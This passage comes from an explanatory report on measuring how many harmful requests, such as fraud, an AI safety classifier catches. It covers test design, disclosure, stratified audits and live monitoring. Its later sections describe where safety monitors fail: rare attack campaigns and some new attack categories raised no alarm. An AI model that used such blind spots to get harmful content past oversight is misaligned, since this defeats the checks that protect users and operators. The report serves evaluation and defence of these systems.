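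An unrepresentative source can make measured recall too high or too low. Recall will be too high if the paid writers ask for help with fraud more bluntly than real users do, and it may be too low if the company pays them to be as devious as possible.

A source can look very different without being a harder test. *Splytters* (2026), a software library for making difficult splits, includes an experiment on sentences from film reviews. One method produced training and test sets that a classifier could tell apart with an AUC of 0.995, yet accuracy at judging whether reviews were positive was no lower than with a random split. The two sets differed mainly in sentence length, which hardly affected the task.

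The number of sources also limits what a developer can conclude. A thousand independent messages from one new source measure recall on that source precisely, but they give only one example of how recall changes between sources. If recall is 0.90 on one held-out source and 0.60 on another, the average of 0.75 is a poor prediction for a third. The range is more informative, though two sources are too few to show how widely recall could vary.

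A held-out source also stops being independent once a developer uses it to make choices. If Fomin had chosen the repair that most improved the leave-one-source-out results, the left-out sources would have become validation data, and the measured improvement would have been somewhat too high because the repair was selected for its results on those sources.

Tuning and testing also overlapped in part of the Gemini study. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. The scores included some results on long prompts, which were otherwise kept for the test. Kramár and colleagues disclose this and argue that the designs' strong results on another model and other data make serious contamination unlikely. Those results are reasonable evidence that the designs are good. But because the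 search scored designs partly on long prompts, the final AlphaEvolve design's 95% recall on long attacks does not measure its recall on an unfamiliar kind of text.

They also changed the weight of a missed attack from 1 to 5 after early results showed very high miss rates. They publish results for both weights, so readers can see how much the change mattered.

### What to disclose

Recall can differ greatly between sources, and a single figure does not show this. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) studied classifiers that find sentences about internal deliberations in White House documents. In earlier work on the same documents, the best recall was 0.78 on the easiest batch and 0.60 on the hardest. The main results of that earlier work came from cross-validation that ignored batch and document boundaries, so the training and test sets could contain sentences from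 the same document. Larooij and Graus therefore also report results for the hardest batch alone.

Separate figures also let readers check the combined ones. Kramár and colleagues say they calculated test loss with a weight of 5 for missed attacks, but the losses in their main results match a weight of 2. Readers can find this mismatch, and recalculate the losses with other weights, only because the paper gives the error rate for each source.

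A report of a classifier's recall should include:

- where the training, validation and test texts came from, and who or what labelled them
- how many positives each test source had, how many the classifier caught, and how many templates or authors supplied them
- the false positive rate at the same threshold, and the source of the negatives
- how the developer chose the threshold, and whether it changed between test sets
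- how many candidates the developer tried, including abandoned ones
- every decision that the test data influenced

AI developers rarely publish this much. In a preliminary review of nine published safety disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the disclosures gave the correlation between results on related prompts.

Even exact counts can be ambiguous if the unit is unclear. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't tell what share of the 1,640 responses were judged more harmful than a refusal.

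The fraud company could put the essentials in a short paragraph:

We tried 20 classifiers and set the threshold on 100 fraud requests written by one language model. The chosen classifier then caught 950 of 1,000 new requests that the same model wrote from 50 unused templates (95% interval 0.90 to 0.98). It caught 148 of 200 requests by 40 paid writers whose messages we had not used before (95% interval 0.64 to 0.82). Both intervals assume a correlation of 0.3 between requests from the same template or writer. The false positive rate was 0.010 on harmless messages by the model and 0.014 on harmless messages by the writers.

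## Measuring recall on live traffic

Tests before release use stand-ins for real users. Once the classifier is running, the company can measure recall on live traffic, but only if someone finds the fraud requests the classifier missed among the harmless messages it passed.

If 1 message in 10,000 is a fraud request, reviewers have to label about a million random messages to find 100. At 30 seconds per message, that is about four years of full-time work for one person.

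### Why flagged messages are not enough

A company that already reviews flagged messages can't calculate recall from them alone, because they don't include the fraud requests the classifier missed. Suppose reviewers label 500 flagged messages and find 80 fraud requests. The classifier caught all 80, so measured recall is 80/80 = 1. Any classifier that flags at least one fraud request would get the same score.

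Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when people who test positive on a new test are more likely to have the definitive test. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. If cancer were as common in the patients without biopsies who had the same scan result, there would be about 67 cancers among all patients with abnormal scans and 50 among all those with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

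The mistake is common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had verification bias.

The correction assumes that nothing except the scan result affected who had a biopsy. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, propose newer corrections that rely on the same kind of assumption. The fraud company would violate this assumption if it read unflagged messages only after somebody complained about them. Those messages probably contain more fraud than other unflagged ones, so scaling up from them would make recall look too low. Choosing the messages at random avoids this problem.

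### When another classifier chose the test messages

Selection also distorts tests of a new classifier. Suppose traffic contains 1,000 fraud requests, and the company's old classifier caught 800 of them. A new one catches 760 of those 800, but only 60 of the 200 the old one missed. If the company tests the new classifier only on the old one's confirmed catches, its measured recall is 0.95. Its true recall is 0.82, barely better than the old one's 0.80.

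*ROC curves and nonrandom data* (Cook, 2017) examines how this kind of selection affects AUC. In each simulation, a classifier scored 1,000 cases, half of them positive on average, and only the 500 with the highest scores became test data. The classifier being tested had a true AUC of 0.83.

| How the test cases were chosen | Measured AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.83 |
| By the classifier being tested | 0.72 |
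| By an equally good classifier with unrelated scores | 0.94 |
| By an equally good classifier, correlation 0.5 | 0.80 |
| By a classifier with no predictive value, correlation 0.5 | 0.86 |

When a test set contains only messages the classifier flagged, measured AUC falls because the easy negatives, which have low scores, are missing. Measured recall at a fixed threshold rises because the low-scoring positives are missing too.

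When an unrelated classifier selects the data, AUC can be too high. A negative that the other classifier misclassified usually has some other feature that marks it as negative, and the classifier being tested detects that feature. The company can't assume the direction of the bias unless it knows how the two classifiers are related.

Cook also proposes a correction that infers the missing data by assuming that the scores and each case's underlying tendency to be positive follow a joint normal distribution. In a test on white wines, a classifier's AUC for recognising good ones was 0.83 on all the test wines and 0.60 on the half it had scored highest. The correction estimated the AUC for all the test wines at 0.81, even though the scores were clearly not normally distributed. But good wines were common in that data. When fraud is rare, the correction's estimate of the misses would depend almost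 entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

### A stratified audit

A safer method is to label random samples of both flagged and unflagged messages, then scale each result up to the size of its group. For example, if the classifier flags 5,000 of 1,000,000 messages, the flagged result scales to 5,000 messages and the unflagged result to 995,000.

- Reviewers label 500 of the 5,000 flagged messages and find 80 fraud requests. The estimated number caught is 5,000 × 80/500 = 800.
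- They label 5,000 of the 995,000 unflagged messages and find 1. The estimated number missed is 995,000 × 1/5,000 = 199.

Estimated recall is 800/(800 + 199), or 0.80. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from finding only one missed request in a sample of 5,000. The exact 95% interval for that rate corresponds to between 5 and about 1,109 missed requests in total, so recall could be from about 0.42 to 0.99. Uncertainty in the flagged sample alone would give a range of only about 0.77 to 0.83.

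If the classifier really missed 199 requests, repeating the audit could easily give a different answer:

| Fraud found in 5,000 unflagged messages | Estimated recall | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 6% |

The average estimate over all possible audits is 0.83, slightly above the true 0.80. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found a larger bias in an example from document search, where recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds. True recall was 0.25, but the average estimate from samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents was 0.31.

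Webber also warns that anyone who evaluates their own system and reports only the estimate has an incentive to take a small sample. If the fraud company labelled 500 unflagged messages instead of 5,000, its chance of finding no misses and reporting perfect recall would rise from 37% to 90%. Reporting a confidence interval removes this incentive, because a smaller sample makes the interval wider. Even if the company found no misses among 5,000 messages, it could only say with 95% confidence that recall was at least 0.57.

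Webber tested several ways of calculating the interval. The recommended method starts with a probability distribution for the number of relevant documents in each of the two groups, based on the samples. It then repeatedly draws one value from each distribution, calculates recall for each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the results. For the fraud audit, this gives an interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.97, which is a little narrower than the exact interval but no more useful for deciding whether the classifier is good enough.

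*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors of legal search software for saying that a random sample of 2,400 documents has a 2-point margin of error. That margin applies to a share of all documents, not to recall. If 1 message in 1,000 is a fraud request, 2,400 random messages will contain two or three.

If ten times as many unflagged messages were labelled, 50,000 in all, and 10 were misses, the estimate would still be 0.80, but the interval would shrink to about 0.69 to 0.89. That is narrow enough to be usable but still far from precise.

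### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Missed fraud requests are often more common among messages that scored just below the threshold. The company can label more of these messages, as long as every message has a known chance of selection and each fraud request found is weighted by the inverse of that chance.

Suppose 160 of the 199 missed requests are among the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages, and the other 39 are among the remaining 975,000. If reviewers label 2,500 messages from each group, they will find about 20 misses in the first group, and each will count as 20,000/2,500 = 8 misses in the estimate. They have about a 10% chance of finding a miss in the second group, where each would count as 390. For the same 5,000 labels, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from 199 to about 128.

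The low-scoring group still limits what the company can conclude about recall. If reviewers find no fraud in 2,500 of those messages, the classifier could have missed more than 1,100 fraud requests among the 975,000, and recall could be below 0.40. The company can rule this out only by labelling many more low-scoring messages or by assuming that fraud rarely gets a very low score. That assumption is risky on a new source. In the example with the stock phrase, a quarter of real fraud requests contained neither the phrase nor a fraud word, so they got the lowest possible score.

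In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combine stratified sampling with importance sampling. They divide the data into groups, sample each group in proportion to its size, and within each group favour items whose scores suggest the classifier is likely to be wrong. On a proprietary data set where the classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time, 500 labels chosen this way gave as precise an estimate of the error rate as about 3,200 random ones.

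The gains were smaller elsewhere. On credit card default data, 500 labels were as useful as about 710 random ones. On a breast cancer data set, sampling by score without dividing the data into groups was slightly worse than random sampling, because the scores predicted the errors poorly. The method can also do worse than simpler ones when scores or groups are badly chosen. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro measured the overall error rate and left other measures to future work, so the gains for recall could differ.

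Another option is to update the sampling after each batch of labels, as *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) proposes for data with very rare positives. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro found that this kind of adaptive sampling beat their own method on images of handwritten digits, and its advantage grew as the number of labels rose from 100 to 1,400. Adaptive sampling requires labels to arrive in stages, so it suits a company with permanent reviewers better than one that sends out a single batch for labeling.

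### What a second detector adds

A second detector can find fraud requests that the company's classifier missed because it scored them very low. Suppose review confirms 800 of the classifier's catches and 500 of the second detector's, with 400 messages in both sets. The classifier's estimated recall is then 400/500 = 0.80, and the estimated total number of fraud requests is 800/0.80 = 1,000.

Epidemiologists call this capture-recapture. *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013* used it to estimate the total number of cases, then divided the number of reported cases by that total to estimate the sensitivity of disease reporting.

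The estimate is correct only if the second detector is equally likely to catch a fraud request whether or not the first one caught it. Two classifiers trained on text from the same generator will probably miss many of the same requests. Suppose the first detector also caught 460 of the 500 requests that the second one caught. Estimated recall is then 0.92, even if the true total is still 1,000 and true recall is 0.80.

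Public health researchers have the same problem when one report of a case prompts another. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because checking whether two are related takes a third. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* quotes earlier work stating that the method's assumptions can't be tested directly. *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2014) points out that if two screening tests are used and nobody who was negative on both is checked, researchers can't work out how common the disease is in that group without further assumptions.

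A second detector can set an upper limit on recall without that assumption. In the first example it found 100 confirmed misses, so recall on that traffic can't be above 800/900, or 0.89. Such a limit can prove that recall is lower than the company thought, but not that it is high. To estimate how many misses remain, the company can treat the second detector's flags as another group in the stratified audit and label a random sample of the messages that neither detector flagged.

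### Monitoring with few or no labels

Large audits are too expensive to repeat every week, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to tell that a classifier is getting worse. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no labels from live traffic. The method learns from labelled data how signals such as the classifier's confidence relate to errors, then uses those signals to estimate the chance that each new prediction is correct. A statistical test then checks whether estimated accuracy on new data is within a chosen margin of estimated accuracy on the original test data.

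In nearly 29,000 experiments on classifying land use from satellite images, the filter never approved new data on which accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. But the guarantee depends on the estimated chances staying accurate on the new data, which can't be checked without labels. Pouget and colleagues suggest periodically labelling a small sample to correct for this. They also say that the method doesn't handle changes in how common each class is, and that it assumes users aren't trying to defeat it.

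When positives are rare, accuracy is the bigger problem. If recall in the fraud audit fell from 0.80 to 0.40, the classifier would miss about 400 more requests, but accuracy over the 1,000,000 messages would fall by only 0.04 percentage points, too little for any reasonable margin to detect. The filter could also miss a new kind of fraud that the classifier confidently passes, because the filter's estimates are based mainly on the classifier's confidence.

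An older method, *MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022), periodically requests small batches of labels and tracks a measure of how much the incoming data has changed. If that measure has predicted past changes in accuracy, the program waits longer between batches. In tests on spam, weather and face recognition data, this needed up to 40% fewer labels than fixed intervals. Another policy, which requested labels only after an alarm, did not detect a gradual fall in face recognition accuracy as more people wore masks.

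MLDemon's theoretical guarantees assume that expert labels are always right and that the data changes gradually, but a sudden wave of attacks could come and go between batches. MLDemon also estimates accuracy rather than recall, and its experiments used batches of 35 labels. If 1 message in 1,000 is a fraud request, about 97% of batches that size would contain none.

### A monitor built for safety classifiers

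*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) describes a system that is meant to correct a safety classifier and detect when it is getting worse. One probe reads the classifier's internal state when its verdict is "safe", and another when its verdict is "unsafe". Each probe estimates the chance that the verdict disagrees with the company's policy, and the system reverses the verdict if that chance is above 50%. In tests with three classifiers and two data sets, the system caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed.

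The monitor counts how often the probes report low confidence in a verdict and raises an alarm when the count stays above normal. Sandoval and Topcu tested it with Llama Guard 3 by adding a new category of harm to recorded traffic until that category made up 30% of the items. The monitor detected all 100 simulated attacks, typically when attacks had reached 11.5% of traffic, and raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs without attacks. A simpler monitor that tracked the classifier's scores also detected all 100, slightly later and with no false alarms.

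After an alarm, reviewers label 300 items to retrain the probes, and can repeat this up to three times. An update is accepted only if recall and the false positive rate on a separate set of 300 labelled items are each within 5 points of their values before the attack. An update passed in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels used.

That result is weaker evidence of repair than it appears. Recall on the 300 items improved in only 44 of the 79 cases, was unchanged in 27 and fell in 8. The standard error of that recall was 3 to 7 points, about the size of the tolerance. In one case that Sandoval and Topcu examined closely, the classifier and its updated probe failed on a set of 300 items and passed on a set of 2,820. Trying up to four updates on the same 300 items also inflates the measured recall slightly through selection.

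The audits can be this small because unsafe items were common in the data. In the case examined closely, 47 of the 300 items were unsafe. A random sample of 300 messages from the fraud company's traffic would usually contain no fraud.

The monitor can also fail to raise the alarm that starts an audit. A campaign that made up 1 in 1,000 messages would probably not change the counts enough to trigger it, and neither would attacks on which the probes wrongly rate the verdict as reliable. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of attacks, updating the monitor's baseline for normal traffic after each repair. Two sequences ended when a new category of attack, fraud in one and material harm in the other, set off no alarm. Without an alarm, no messages were labeled, so nobody could tell whether the classifier had missed anything.

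The system needs access to the classifier's internal state. When the probes had only the classifier's score, they caught far fewer of the items the classifier missed, because it had confidently labeled many of them safe. An audit that concentrated on messages near the threshold would be limited for the same reason.

All the attacks were simulated, in English and limited to single exchanges. A company could still use such a monitor to decide when to run an extra audit, but it would also need scheduled audits in case recall fell without triggering an alarm.

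### Mistakes by labellers

When positives are rare, a few wrong labels can badly distort an audit's estimate of recall. Suppose reviewers wrongly label 1 harmless message in 1,000 as fraud. Among the 5,000 unflagged messages, they would report about 5 false cases in addition to the real one. The company would then estimate 1,194 misses instead of 199, and recall would appear to be 0.40. A second reviewer can fix most of this with little extra work by checking every unflagged message that the first one labelled as fraud.

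Fraud that reviewers overlook is harder to correct for. If they overlook a tenth of both the flagged and the unflagged fraud, estimated recall stays at 0.80, because the caught and missed counts shrink by the same proportion. But the fraud the classifier missed is probably subtler. If reviewers recognise 90% of the flagged fraud and 60% of the unflagged fraud, estimated recall rises to 0.86. Hiding the classifier's verdict from reviewers should help, since they may look less carefully at messages they know it passed.

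Language models can label far more messages than people can, but their errors can distort measured recall just as much as people's. Sandoval and Topcu's labels came from OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, which agreed with human labels on 92% of items in one data set and 93% in the other. That agreement is high enough to compare systems on data where unsafe items are common. But in the fraud audit, a model that wrongly labelled 1% of harmless messages as fraud would make recall appear to be 0.07. The company could instead use the model to choose messages for people to check, as long as people also checked a random sample of the messages it didn't choose.

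### Messages that reviewers cannot read

Users may not expect a stranger to read their conversations, and some customers' contracts may forbid it. Medical researchers face a similar limit. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that giving every patient the same definitive test may not be ethical. Removing names and account numbers protects users, but it can remove the details that reveal a fraud. If reviewers sample near the threshold, they read fewer private messages for each miss they find.

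If reviewers can read only some customers' messages, the audit measures recall only for those customers. Suppose recall is 0.80 for them, and a third of all fraud requests come from customers whose messages reviewers cannot read. Overall recall could then be anything from 0.53 to 0.87, even before allowing for sampling error. More labels from the readable messages would not narrow this range. To narrow it, the company would have to assume that the two groups write similar fraud requests, which is doubtful if people planning fraud can choose the more private service.
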